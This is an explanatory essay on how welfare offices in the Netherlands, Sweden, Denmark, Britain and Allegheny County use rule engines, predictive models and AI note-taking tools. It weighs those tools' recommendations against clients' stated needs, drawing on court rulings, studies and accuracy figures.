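# When a Welfare Tool Recommends Refusal and the Client Says the Need Is Real: Algorithmic Decisions in Municipal Social Welfare

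## What does it mean for a welfare tool and a client to disagree?

Local welfare offices in cities, municipalities and counties decide whether a person gets public help with money, care or housing. The person who asks for or receives help is the client. The official who decides the case, or prepares the decision, is the caseworker. Some offices also use a tool, meaning software that turns administrative records into advice. These records are data that public bodies already hold on the client, such as address, income and past services. Some tools apply eligibility rules written in advance, and others estimate a probability from past cases. The tool's output for one client is its recommendation.

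A tool has no opinions, so saying that it disagrees with a client means that its recommendation does not fit the client's stated need. The stated need is what the client tells the office they lack, whether in an application, an interview or an appeal. Someone then has to decide whether to rely on the recommendation or the stated need, and that choice depends a good deal on what the office was deciding.

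### What local offices decide

Income support is means-tested and tops up incomes that fall below a set limit. One-off payments cover a single cost, such as a cooker or a house move. Home care provides a number of hours of help in the household. Housing decisions allocate either a social home or a bed in a shelter.

Countries divide this work differently between levels of government. The Netherlands handed much of it to municipalities in 2015 and expected them to do it more cheaply than the national state had, according to *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's dissertation on Rotterdam's welfare department. Finland did the opposite in 2017, when it moved basic social assistance, its last-resort income support, from municipal offices to Kela, a national agency.

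Deciding on even a small one-off payment can take a lot of judgement. Dutch law entitles people to such a payment for necessary costs that arise from special circumstances and that they cannot meet alone. The Dutch municipality of Zwolle has published notes on how it applies this rule to household goods (Gemeente Zwolle, 2024). It refuses by default, because people are expected to save for items such as a fridge out of their ordinary benefit. To approve a payment, a caseworker must establish that the goods are necessary, that no other scheme covers them, that a repair will not do and that the client could not have saved up. If savings fall short, the caseworker also asks whether the purchase can wait, as it often can for worn floor covering or a television. The notes list some special circumstances, such as leaving a homeless shelter or a long prison term, but others can also qualify.

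Income support and similar payments are entitlements. The office owes them to everyone who meets the conditions, and the number of other applicants is not a reason to refuse. Housing places, however, are rationed. If forty households qualify and nine homes are empty, thirty-one households will wait, however good their claims. A low score in the housing queue does not mean that the client has no need, or even that the office doubts the need.

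In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a study of American public services, Lipsky (1980) observed that clients ought, as citizens, to claim everything the law entitles them to, but feel obliged to limit their demands because they can see that resources are short. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) point out in *Automated Discretion* that fully assessing each welfare applicant's personal situation would take more attention than social services have. In practice, then, even an office that is not allowed to ration money limits how much it checks each case, which is one reason offices want tools.

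### Why caseworkers have discretion

Discretion is the freedom that law and the organisation leave a caseworker to judge an individual case. Lipsky uses the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who have a lot of discretion and deal with citizens face to face, such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers. He argues that their separate decisions add up to the policy that citizens experience, whatever the legislature wrote. More rules do not necessarily reduce discretion. For example, welfare regulations in the United States were so long, and changed so often, that workers could only enforce them selectively.

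Lipsky gives three reasons why discretion survives. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme. Others require a response to the human side of a case, because the public wants its agencies to be compassionate as well as impartial. Discretion also supports workers' self-regard and clients' belief that workers can help them. This third reason explains why discretion persists but doesn't show that clients benefit from it.

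Human officials have sometimes judged need on plainly bad grounds. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the old Dutch student grants department, a national body, where the head might see a student arrive by car and conclude that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Officials there gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

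Computers gradually took this sort of judgement away from officials. In the mid-1960s they only stored data and printed the officials' decisions. But automating one step forced the department to standardise the steps before it. A template for letters, for example, needs fixed categories of case, which in turn need fixed items of information. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. From 1986 staff typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that follows, applicants enter their own data and no official handles individual cases. Discretion moves to the people who write the software and decide what a vague legal term will mean in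 code.

Bovens and Zouridis limit their thesis to large "decision-making factories", and two of the conditions they name suggest that local welfare offices will automate more slowly. Laws with an if-then structure are easier to program than laws that only list interests to weigh, and the Zwolle notes show a great deal of weighing. The pressure to automate is also weaker where many independent agencies do the work. Kersing describes a mixture in which the first contact between client and caseworker has moved from a meeting to a digital form, but face-to-face contact continues alongside digital contact. In *Front-Line Public Servants' Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making*, a master's thesis based on interviews in Estonia and Denmark, Huynh (2025) found a similar split by type of work. Officials who handle cash benefits, where criteria such as income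 and residence recur, were open to more automation, but those who arrange social services and judge case by case were sceptical.

Lipsky also noticed that reformers limit discretion at some times and increase it at others, and this continues. The Finnish bill that centralised social assistance called for limited discretion, but also for a considerable number of provisions that require it. In *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration*, Tuomola and Saikkonen compared three government bills with six versions of Kela's guidelines on cutting the benefit of clients who refuse work or neglect their obligations. The guidelines told officers increasingly firmly to use discretion. However, the 2023 version dropped the instructions for cuts smaller than the standard 20 or 40 percent, and actual cuts still followed those percentages. Tuomola and Saikkonen suspect that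 the discretion is largely symbolic. This is an inference, because they studied documents and did not observe officers at work, but the fixed percentages make it a reasonable one. In the Netherlands, a reform of the Participation Act (the law behind municipal income support) is loosening the rules again. Part of it has applied since January 2026, and the rest follows in January 2027. Stimulansz's guide for municipalities, *Handreiking Participatiewet in balans* (2026), lists giving professionals enough room to help as one of the reform's aims.

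### Refusals, flags, scores and drafts

When people say that an algorithm turned someone down, they may mean any of four things.

A refusal is a conclusion that, on the available data, the client does not meet the eligibility conditions. It may be only a recommendation, or it may go straight to the client.

A flag for investigation sends the case to a person and contains no such conclusion. In the national Dutch child benefit scheme, the computer made 77 percent of decisions on applications in 2014, according to Zouridis and colleagues. Civil servants made the rest, some because the case was tagged for possible fraud and others because it involved another country and the database lacked the necessary data. So a flag can mean either suspicion or missing data, and the client may not be able to tell which. If the office withholds payment while it investigates, the flag has the effect of a refusal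 until the investigation ends.

A priority score ranks a client relative to other applicants, so someone whose circumstances have not changed can drop down the list when worse-off applicants join it.

A drafted decision is a letter granting or refusing assistance, with an amount and reasons, ready for a caseworker to approve. It has no formal effect until the caseworker acts, but it sets the default, and people tend to follow a machine's advice even against other evidence (automation bias). Defaults can also outlast their legal basis. Finnish law allows a cut in social assistance for at most two months at a time, but Tuomola and Saikkonen report that under Kela's 2018 guidelines the reduced amount was copied by default into later decisions.

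### An invented example

In an invented case, a client has separated from a partner who has a job. The partner has moved out and taken the bed and the fridge, but has not yet reported the move, so the address register still lists both of them in the home. The client asks the municipality for a one-off payment to replace them. The tool uses the address register data, counts the partner's wages as household income, calculates a total above the limit and recommends refusal.

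The problem in this case is a wrong entry in a register. Nobody has lied, the tool's arithmetic is correct, and the rule about partners is sensible.

### Disagreement over a fact

In the invented case, the client and the tool disagree about who lives in the home. That question has a factual answer, and evidence from outside the record, such as the ex-partner's new lease or a home visit, can settle it.

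The Rotterdam district court ruled on a real dispute of this sort (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2024). A mother had received income support as a single parent since February 2024. When she applied, she was not yet registered at the address, and her ex-partner, the father of her child, was on the lease. Officials visited and saw men's clothing, but found no reason to reject the application. In May the ex-partner registered at her address. She said that he had no fixed home and used hers only for post. Officials visited again and found him there in a bathrobe, along with two pairs of his shoes and a quantity of his clothes. In a provisional ruling, the judge let the withdrawal of her benefit stand. Because the two had a child together, the only open question was whether both had their main residence in the home, meaning the place where the centre of a person's life lies. A court decides this on concrete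 facts, not on how the two people regard their relationship.

The ruling mentions no tool, but a tool that read the same register would have led to the same question. The register did not decide the matter either time. In February it lacked an entry for the mother, and the office paid her anyway. In May it matched what the officials saw, but it was their visit that discredited her explanation. A welfare office that treats an address entry as the answer, rather than as evidence to check with a visit, will sometimes refuse a person who is telling the truth.

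A wrong entry can also affect a client's claims for several kinds of help. Dirkzwager's *Jurisprudentie Sociaal Domein mei 2025* (2025), a law firm's digest of rulings, includes a home care case in which the same court accepted that a municipality may expect a partner in a shared household to do the usual chores. The client in the invented example could therefore miss out on hours of household help, as well as a bed, because of the wrongly recorded partner.

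### Disagreement over need

If the ex-partner reports the move and the tool runs again, the income problem disappears. But under Zwolle's notes, caseworkers calculating costs after a divorce or similar event should assume that the client has kept at least half of the usual household goods. A tool with that assumption built in could reduce or refuse the payment for a client who has neither a bed nor a fridge. This could happen even with every record correct, because no register shows who took the household goods.

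In a disagreement over need, the records are correct but leave out what matters. The Zwolle notes include an example. After a divorce, a child who regularly sleeps at the client's home might not count as the client's dependant. The caseworker may then depart from the definition of a dependant and pay for a bed.

To settle such a case, someone has to find out how the client actually lives and apply a standard of what is necessary that the office can defend. More data analysis will not settle it. Dutch courts test whether the municipality's reasoning holds up. Dirkzwager's *Jurisprudentie Sociaal Domein november 2025* (2025) summarises an Amsterdam case in which a man with a mild intellectual disability and psychological complaints, who lived beside a busy roundabout, asked for help with moving and furnishing costs. The municipality refused, relying on advice that the noise harmed him but fell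 outside the law on social support. The court found the reasoning in the advice defective and ruled for the man. Dirkzwager's *Jurisprudentie Sociaal Domein maart 2025* (2025) reports a ruling that a municipality could not base a client's hours of laundry help on a 2019 table of standard times, because it was unclear how the times had been set.

Even when both sides agree that a need is real, the client may not get the money. In a case against Zwolle that reached the Centrale Raad van Beroep (2021), the highest Dutch court for most welfare disputes, a divorced man asked for €20,845.30 to furnish a home of his own and got a loan of €3,438. Both sides accepted that the costs were necessary, but they disagreed about whether he should have provided for them himself. He said that he did not have the household goods allotted to him in the divorce and could not have foreseen the move. After going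 through five years of his life, the court answered that he had been living with his brother since 2014, had told the office at the time that he wanted to leave, and could have saved.

### Disagreement over priority

In another version of the invented example, the client asks for social housing. The address is correct, and the office agrees that the client needs somewhere to live, but the tool's score still places the client behind families sleeping in a shelter.

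More proof of need will not help a client contest a ranking unless it bears on something the ranking counts. The client can check whether the office scored the case correctly, which is a dispute over facts. Any remaining disagreement is about the criteria, such as whether a year on the waiting list should count for more than a child's asthma. Evidence can inform that choice, but it is still a political one, and the people who set the weights make it long before any client applies. To show that the ranking treated them unfairly, a client also needs to know something about the households ahead of them, whose files are private.

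Lipsky remarks that agencies often make exceptions and find additional resources, so a client has some reason to press their case, though doing so may annoy the people who decide. But when the number of homes is fixed, an exception for one household makes another wait longer.

The payment for the bed and the fridge, by contrast, is an entitlement, and other people's greater needs are no reason to refuse it. Zwolle can tell clients to spend up to four weeks looking for household goods on their own before it pays, but it exempts mattresses and white goods from the wait.

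## How do a client's records become a recommendation to refuse?

In the invented case, an outdated address entry led a tool to recommend refusing money for a bed and a fridge. Several steps lie between such an entry and the recommendation a caseworker sees, and each can introduce mistakes. The steps differ between rule engines, which apply written rules, and predictive models, which estimate a probability from past cases.

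### A rule engine in a Dutch municipality

Caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch municipality use a rule engine called Avola to assess who is eligible for welfare benefits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how the municipality runs and supervises Avola.

The work starts with the statute. Avola is a "no-code" product, so people can build its rules without programming, and legal experts check the result against the law. A rule engine needs conditions that are either true or false, so vague legal terms need exact definitions. If the law limits help to households below a certain income, someone must decide who counts as the household, which register shows that people live together and which month's income to use. They make these choices long before a client applies, which is the shift of discretion that Bovens and Zouridis described.

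The tool then needs facts about the client. The assessment includes a check against the Dutch population register (BRP) and Suwinet, a system municipalities use to look up income and benefit data held by other public bodies.

The engine then checks the facts against its conditions. A client usually has to meet all of them to be eligible, so failing one is enough for a negative recommendation. Suppose the rules use ten facts and each fact is correct for 99 percent of clients. If the errors are independent, all ten facts are correct for 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, of clients, and nearly one client in ten has at least one wrong fact. Many of those errors won't change the recommendation, and some will favour the client, but every extra condition adds another way to reach a mistaken refusal.

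The caseworker makes the decision, as the municipality stresses in its public algorithm register, an online list of the software it uses. However, quality assurance staff check whether departures from Avola's recommendation are justified. If they check only departures, a caseworker who wrongly follows the tool attracts less attention than one who rightly overrides it. One participant in the study, a legal adviser from a civil society organisation, suspected that time pressure and having to write a justification might discourage caseworkers from disagreeing. No caseworkers took part, so no participant could confirm this from experience.

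Eight people took part: four municipal employees who managed Avola or the municipality's algorithm policy, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of them annotated a map of the system in workshops. The researchers merged the maps and applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method also used for aircraft and power plants. The analyst names a loss to prevent, such as the wrongful refusal of a benefit, and maps who controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. The analyst then looks for actions, or failures to act, that could cause the loss under bad conditions, and writes out how this might happen.

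In one of the resulting scenarios, the BRP or Suwinet data are out of date, either because the client has not reported a change or because of a database fault. The caseworker assumes that bad data cannot affect a tool that "implements the law", accepts its recommendation and refuses an eligible client. This scenario is hypothetical. An ombudsman employee raised the problem of outdated data, but the researchers do not describe a real client this happened to. Their method is good at finding ways a system could fail, but it cannot show how often it does.

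The municipality also could not have said how often Avola gives wrong advice. De Troya and colleagues obtained its internal assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights and found that it did not track error metrics. In the field for those metrics, the municipality answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without a count, nobody can know that they are marginal. The municipality also acknowledged that it lacked proper tools for evaluating and auditing the algorithm. The company that built Avola may have tested it rigorously, but the assessment contains no results from such tests. So there is little evidence that Avola's advice is rarely wrong, though there is also none that it is often wrong.

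### Trelleborg and Kungsbacka

Trelleborg, a city of about 40,000 people in southern Sweden, went further and let software make some decisions without a caseworker. It was the first Swedish municipality to do so in its social services, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation*, which describes the system as of early 2020.

People who applied for financial aid for the first time met a caseworker. They then had to reapply every month, and if they did so online, software processed the application. It compared the income and expenses on the new form with those of the previous month. It also retrieved data such as tax statements, income and student loans from a database that combined records from seven agencies. If the client's situation had changed significantly, the software passed the application to a caseworker. Otherwise it approved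 or refused the application itself. Software handled about one in three reapplications, and a decision that used to take up to two days could arrive in under a minute.

The municipality argued that every client still got an individual assessment, because a caseworker saw them at the start and a person looked at any new circumstances. That later review depends on the software detecting the change. A client whose income and rent stay the same while their health gets worse may look unchanged on a form about money. Repeated errors are also hard to catch, since a figure that was wrong last month will match the same wrong figure this month. The invented client would probably have reached a caseworker if they had reported the separation on the form, but perhaps not if they had left it out because they assumed the office already knew.

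A municipal official told AlgorithmWatch that the city paid out less after it introduced the software and moved staff to other work. The staff had more time to meet clients, so some clients may have found jobs sooner. The software may also have refused people whom a caseworker would have helped. Either would reduce total spending, so the drop alone is not enough to tell which happened.

Trelleborg's rule engine was hard to inspect, although rule engines are supposed to be transparent. In June 2018, Simon Vinge, the chief economist of a social workers' union, asked the city how the software reached decisions. More than a year later, after complaining to the parliamentary ombudsman, Vinge received some screenshots and a flow chart. A journalist, Freddi Ramel, requested the source code, and a court rejected the city's argument that it was a trade secret. The code contained 136,000 lines of rules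 in 127 files, some of them apparently obsolete, along with the names and social security numbers of about 250 people. A patient reader could sketch a rough decision tree from the code. But without the data that the software used, nobody could be certain what the rules did, and Vinge still did not know what would lead to a refusal.

When Lupita Svensson, a social work researcher at Lund University, asked municipalities how they had designed such software, they said they had followed the way social workers already handled cases. Svensson saw a risk that the code would preserve the norms and values in that practice. The people who write the rules for a rule engine may copy old habits into it, even though the engine itself does not learn from old cases.

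Other municipalities took an interest in the "Trelleborg model", which combined automation with a reorganisation of welfare work. When Kungsbacka introduced the model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers resigned in protest, and most did not return. A union representative, Inger Grahn, gave two reasons. Swedish law at the time allowed municipal committees to delegate decisions to an employee, and almost everyone except Trelleborg and its lawyers thought this excluded software. The model also moved financial aid from the social services department to the department of work, and caseworkers feared that an office focused on jobs would miss other problems in a family, such as those affecting the children's welfare. The resignations were therefore a protest against the reorganisation as well as the software, and are weak evidence about whether the software made worse decisions.

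By early 2020 Kungsbacka had still not introduced full automation. In a survey that the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions published in November 2019, 8 percent of municipalities used some form of automation in this field, and only Trelleborg used it to make decisions. In January 2020 the government ordered an inquiry into automated decisions by municipalities.

### What a predictive model learns from

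Developers build a predictive model from a large number of past cases instead of writing eligibility rules. Each case pairs the data that the office held on a client with a label, the outcome that the model should learn to predict. The label might record that an investigation found an irregularity, or that the client was still unemployed a year later. A training procedure then searches for the combination of data that best reproduces the labels. For a new client with records *x*, the model estimates P(*y* = 1 | *x*), the probability of the label *y* given those records. The office chooses a threshold and flags the clients who score above it, as Amsterdam and Rotterdam did with models that selected welfare clients for investigation.

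The score's meaning depends on the label, *y*. If *y* stands for "a caseworker refused this application", the model learns to predict refusals, including mistaken ones. If *y* stands for "an investigation found an error", only investigated clients have reliable labels. When past investigators mostly looked at one group, the model learns a lot about that group's errors and almost nothing about anyone else's. With either label, the score doesn't estimate whether the client needs help.

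A project at a municipal job centre near Copenhagen shows how weak the labels can be. The evidence comes from employment services, although the same office also handled cash benefits. In *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) studied the centre while computer scientists on the same project tried to predict long-term unemployment from its records. The scientists counted a job within a year as a good outcome, so they needed to know how past cases had ended. But when caseworkers closed a client's period in one category, the reason they recorded most often was "other" or a change to another category, so the records often did not show whether the client had found work. The developers noticed and reported the problem. If they had used the closing codes as they were, the model would still have produced a score for every client.

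The categories were also unreliable. Danish law divided these clients into those "ready to work", meaning able to take a full-time job within three months, and those who first needed other measures, such as training. The number of categories had recently fallen from five to two, and the government wanted to move another 20,700 people towards the "ready to work" group. Caseworkers explained that a client's category could change even if nothing in their life had. A policy drive like this can therefore have the same effect on the category history used by a model as thousands of people recovering.

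The choice of predictors causes a different problem. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on child protection tools that used a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict the risk of maltreatment. Parents who argue with an official, perhaps with good reason, could then look more dangerous to their children. The paper also cites reviews that found such tools concentrate on a family's deficits and ignore its strengths. Income support is a different field, but welfare records have a similar slant. Public data include visits to a debt adviser or a shelter, but not a loan from a brother or nights spent on his sofa.

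Whether such traces hurt the client depends on what the tool is for. In a model built to detect irregularities, a long history with public services may make the client look more suspicious. In the Allegheny Housing Assessment, an American tool that ranks homeless people for housing, the same kind of history can move a person up the list.

### Missing and unwritten facts

Both kinds of tool depend on what is in the file, and some facts reach it late. A client may take weeks to report a move, and a medical record may take longer to arrive than the caseworker can wait. At the Danish job centre, a caseworker needed documents to show that a client was unfit for work. Some medical records lacked the necessary detail, and some clients refused or missed an examination. Petersen and colleagues found that caseworkers repeatedly had to class people as "ready to work" when they believed the opposite.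 One of these clients had not worked for eight years, and the caseworker was sure something was wrong but had no document to prove it.

When a field in a record is empty, the office has to assume something until evidence arrives. At the job centre, it assumed the client was fit for work. A rule engine that grants an allowance only when there is a medical report on file has the same kind of assumption built in. In both cases, the person with the least paperwork is at a disadvantage, and may be too ill or too frightened to see a doctor.

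Other facts stay out of the file because caseworkers decide not to write them down. Petersen and colleagues observed and interviewed seven caseworkers during four weeks of fieldwork, spread over seven months in 2018 and 2019. Among themselves, the caseworkers divided both official categories into "heavy" and "light" clients. A light client might manage a part-time job with the right support, while a heavy one had medical conditions or other problems that made work unrealistic. Staff used these labels to share out cases and to decide whom to invite to a course, but they did not enter them in the system.

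The unwritten judgement sometimes changed how a caseworker applied the law. One client in the "ready to work" group, whom the researchers call Lene, had to send two job applications a week. Her caseworker thought even getting up in the morning was hard for her, and asked for two in two weeks instead. The caseworker knew the law did not allow this, but expected a sanction to make Lene's condition worse. A tool that compared Lene's applications with the legal minimum would have found the breach but not the reason for it.

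The caseworkers had moral reasons for leaving things out of the records. Clients have a right to read their files, and nobody would want to find themselves described as "heavy". The staff also worried that a label would remain after the person had changed. One had taken over a client whom a colleague described as aggressive, and found that he wasn't. The centre's plan to introduce AI made them more reluctant, since software could use a passing remark in later decisions.

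Seven caseworkers in one office are too few to show how common this is, and the coming AI project may have made them more guarded. But their reasons would apply in any welfare office that lets clients see their files. Fuller records would not clearly be better, because the informal vocabulary included "lazy" and "psychopaths" as well as more sympathetic descriptions. Writing everything down would have given a tool the staff's prejudices along with their insight. Because the records are incomplete, the caseworker in a dispute may know about a client's need for which the tool has no data.

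### Notes written by a language model

A client's account usually enters the file through notes that a caseworker takes during a conversation. In British social care, software now writes many of these notes. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use AI transcription tools in social care, citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. These tools record a conversation, transcribe it and use a language model to draft a summary or a formal document. A social worker is supposed to correct the draft before entering it into the case system.

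The Institute interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers who had used the tools in England and Scotland. They came from 17 local authorities, according to *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article in Professional Social Work, the magazine of the British Association of Social Workers. Many were enthusiastic. Some said the tools halved the time they spent on documents, though others saved only two or three minutes here and there. Several could listen properly because they no longer had to take notes, and some thought the tools captured things they would have forgotten. A better record of what the client said would help the client in any later dispute.

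In the same interviews, interviewees also described serious errors. One draft mentioned suicidal ideation although the client had never spoken of it, and the social worker noticed and removed it. But one interviewee had seen a child's file that still contained wrong names and irrelevant talk about a cat because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly.

Social workers vary greatly in how well they check the drafts. In CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a webinar by a Scottish centre for children's care, the Institute's researcher Oliver Bruff said that some skim the draft for two minutes, while others compare it line by line with their memory of the conversation. Some of those who check line by line save no time, which is a problem for councils that bought the tools to save time. No interviewee reported errors remaining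 in their own records, but several had seen them in colleagues' work. The interviewees may have been more careful than their colleagues, but they may also have missed errors in their own records.

Nobody knows how often such errors reach the files. Bruff explained that evaluations mostly cover a single council and measure efficiency, although a few councils have studied quality in depth. Professional Social Work quotes a social worker whose team discussed the time the tool saved more often than the quality of the notes. Interviews can establish that errors occur, but measuring how often would require comparing a sample of finished notes with the recordings.

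People who deal with social care seem to care a lot about whether a social worker checks the AI's notes. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, by Meers, Leishman and colleagues, reports a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England. As Jed Meers explained at the CELCIS webinar, each carer read one of three descriptions of a needs assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, an AI tool took the notes and the social worker checked the summary. The third mentioned no check. Ratings fell on almost every measure when the check was missing. With a check, the AI version scored higher than handwritten notes on whether the person could give enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on whether they were treated as a person. The carers were judging a written description, and most could not know that a social worker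 may check a summary by skimming it for two minutes.

Errors in summaries of existing records can be harder to notice. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took descriptions of the needs of 617 older people from a London council's files and made a male and a female version of each, identical apart from gender. Four language models then summarised every version at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Any systematic difference between the summaries for men and women had to come from the models.

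Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma used terms for physical health about 5 percent more often for men than for women, and terms for mental health about 8 percent more often. The word "disabled" appeared 18 times in its summaries about men and once in those about women. In one pair of summaries based on the same history, the man's listed a hospital visit after a fall and treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's described a fall and "subsequent health complications". A manager who reads only the summary could easily think the man's needs were greater.

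The average gap was small, and Rickman tested summaries, not decisions about care. An assessor who later meets the woman may correct the impression. Both models date from 2024, and the versions tested were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so the result for Gemma does not carry over to the products that councils buy now. Still, the test shows that two models of the same generation can differ sharply on the same files, so a council has to test the one it intends to use.

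Rickman also searched the summaries for medical terms that were absent from the original notes. The models invented such a term 18 times in about 1.6 million possible instances. Most of the gender gap came from omissions. A caseworker who knows the client may notice an invented diagnosis, but nothing in the summary shows that something was left out. To find an omission, the caseworker has to go back to the full record, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

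Caseworkers may also want a language model to find what matters in a long file. Moon and colleagues tried this with a Canadian child protection agency, using Llama 3.1 to find case notes relevant to the goals in a family's service plan. The model could help track progress and identify gaps in the work. It failed to find developments that only a trained social worker would recognise as important, which were the ones practitioners most wanted help with. Newer models may do better, but they can still only search what someone has written down.

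A recording can also change whose account is trusted. *Making Visible, Making Invisible* describes a trial in South Korea in which four social workers used an AI note-taking tool for two weeks while visiting older people at home. The tool picked up information that the workers had missed, and they found and corrected its errors. But they began to check their own observations against the recording and the AI's citations, and to give these more authority than their own impressions or what the client said. Clients and workers also spoke differently because they expected the tool to record them. The trial was tiny, but the effect is plausible. It could harm a client who plays down a problem while being recorded and describes it honestly later, because the office would then have a record in the client's own words that contradicts the stated need.

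## Do records measure need better than the client's own account?

Until August 2020, caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, interviewed homeless people and turned their answers into a score used to rank them for long-term housing. Since then a predictive model, the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), has calculated the score from county records. Caseworkers still give some clients a short survey, so researchers can compare the two kinds of score.

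The county has to rank households because it has too few homes. In 2019, about 800 places came free, while more than 2,000 eligible households were assessed, according to *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) from Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS). Some places are in permanent supportive housing, which has no time limit and serves people with a disabling condition, and others offer help for a limited period.

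### Why the county gave up the interview

The interview could take 45 minutes and followed the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), the most common questionnaire of its kind in the United States. Clients had to tell a caseworker whether they had tried to harm themselves, exchanged sex for money or shared a needle, and a fixed formula turned their answers into a score. The vendor chose the weights in the formula and published little about how it chose them.

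The Centre for Social Data Analytics, the New Zealand research group that built AHA, reports the county's objections in *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020). The county thought that people in a housing crisis might not remember painful events accurately or want to describe them. It already held much of the information in its data warehouse, which links records from many public services. Clients who revealed a great deal and then got nothing might also stop trusting the agency. Too many clients scored high enough to join the waiting list but never high enough to get a home.

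The Centre found that many clients whose records showed time in jail had said in the interview that they had never been in jail, which gives some support to the worry about accuracy. But people hoping for a home have an obvious reason to hide a jail record from the office that allocates housing. The finding shows that clients' accounts of a stigmatised past are unreliable, but it is much weaker evidence that they misdescribe what they need.

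### What shelter residents thought of the change

Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020) describes five focus groups that the county held with 29 residents of local shelters in January and February 2020. Residents found the interview long, repetitive and upsetting. One had seen an older person hang up in frustration after the caseworker kept asking them to repeat themselves. Overall, the residents preferred the plan to use records.

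The residents had conditions, though. They wanted to check the information, and a woman who had recently moved from another state pointed out that the county might have little or no information about her. Another resident said that people go to hospital sometimes for treatment and sometimes for shelter, and that the records might not show which. Some suggested leaving room for a client's current, urgent needs. They also saw merit in the old interview because everyone had to answer the same questions.

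The residents' preference for records is weaker evidence than it looks, because county staff ran the groups. Their guide had them open by explaining that the existing process had limitations and that the new one would be simpler for clients. The residents' worries are more informative, because they raised them despite that introduction.

In reply, the county promised to monitor its data quality and to give a shorter survey to people with little local history. It also pointed to an online portal where clients can view their records and report mistakes. The portal could help a client whose file contains someone else's jail booking, but it is less useful to one who went to the emergency room to get out of the cold, because that record is correct.

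### From records to a score between 1 and 10

The county retrained AHA in August 2025 and explains the new version in Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026). Four component models each estimate the chance of one harm in the 12 months after the assessment:

- at least one inpatient mental health stay paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes
- four or more emergency room visits
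- at least one booking into the county jail
- any shelter stay or contact with a street outreach team, which the county counts as homelessness.

The models use records of past shelter stays, criminal charges, days in jail, health care, child welfare referrals and benefits, and details such as age and sex. The developers trained them on 18,008 assessments from 2016 to 2024. For the two health outcomes, they used 13,673 assessments because they could observe those outcomes only for clients on Medicaid.

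The county had given some of these people homes. If a home keeps someone out of hospital, a model trained on that case could underestimate the risk to similar people who remain homeless. The developers therefore trained the models only on clients who had not received housing, and gave more weight to those who resembled the clients who had. Each component is meant to estimate the chance of harm if the client stays without a home.

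Each component model produces a score from 1 to 20, which the tool converts into points:

| Component score | Points for hospital, emergency room or jail (each) | Points for homelessness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 18–19 | 4 | 12 |
| 15–17 | 3 | 9 |
| 10–14 | 2 | 6 |
| 5–9 | 1 | 3 |
| 1–4 | 0 | 0 |

The county kept the conversion method that the Centre designed in 2020 and added the homelessness column. The county set the top and bottom values in that column, 15 and 3. The values between them follow from its rule that homelessness counts for half of the score and each of the other harms for one-sixth.

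An invented client, a man who often sleeps in shelters, has component scores of 18 for homelessness, 12 for emergency room visits, 6 for jail and 3 for a mental health stay. These earn him 12, 2, 1 and 0 points, for a total of 15 out of a possible 30. The tool compares his total with other clients' totals, which it divides into ten groups of equal size. The county doesn't give the cut-offs between the groups, so an outsider with the point table still can't work out his final score. If 15 points put him above 83 percent of clients, he would be in the ninth group and score 9.

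Suppose the same man had slept in his car instead of in shelters and had put off going to hospital. His homelessness component might be 8 and his emergency room component 4. He would score 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4 points, although he needed a home just as badly.

The difference between a 9 and a 10 can matter a lot for a single client, because the people most likely to get a place are single clients who score 10 and families who score 7 or more. About a tenth of clients receive each score, so many are tied. *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (Allegheny County DHS, 2020) explains that among people with equal scores, the county favours veterans and people who are chronically homeless, meaning that they have a disability and have been homeless for at least a year in total. A member of staff still decides whom to refer to a housing provider, but within strict eligibility rules.

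### How well the score predicts

The county measures the tool's accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen client who suffered a particular harm than to a randomly chosen client who did not. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1.

| Harm within 12 months | All clients | Clients who score 10 | AUC of AHA | AUC of VI-SPDAT |
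|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient mental health stay | 12% | 29% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 24% | 46% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Jail booking | 16% | 39% | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Homelessness | 32% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.52 |

For homelessness, AHA ranks the pair correctly about two times in three. Of the clients who scored 10, 58 percent were homeless again within a year, against 32 percent of all clients. This difference is useful if the county has to choose between clients, but modest for an individual client, since roughly four in ten top scorers had no further recorded homelessness. The top scorers also made up only 16 percent of the clients who were recorded as homeless again, partly because they are a tenth of all clients.

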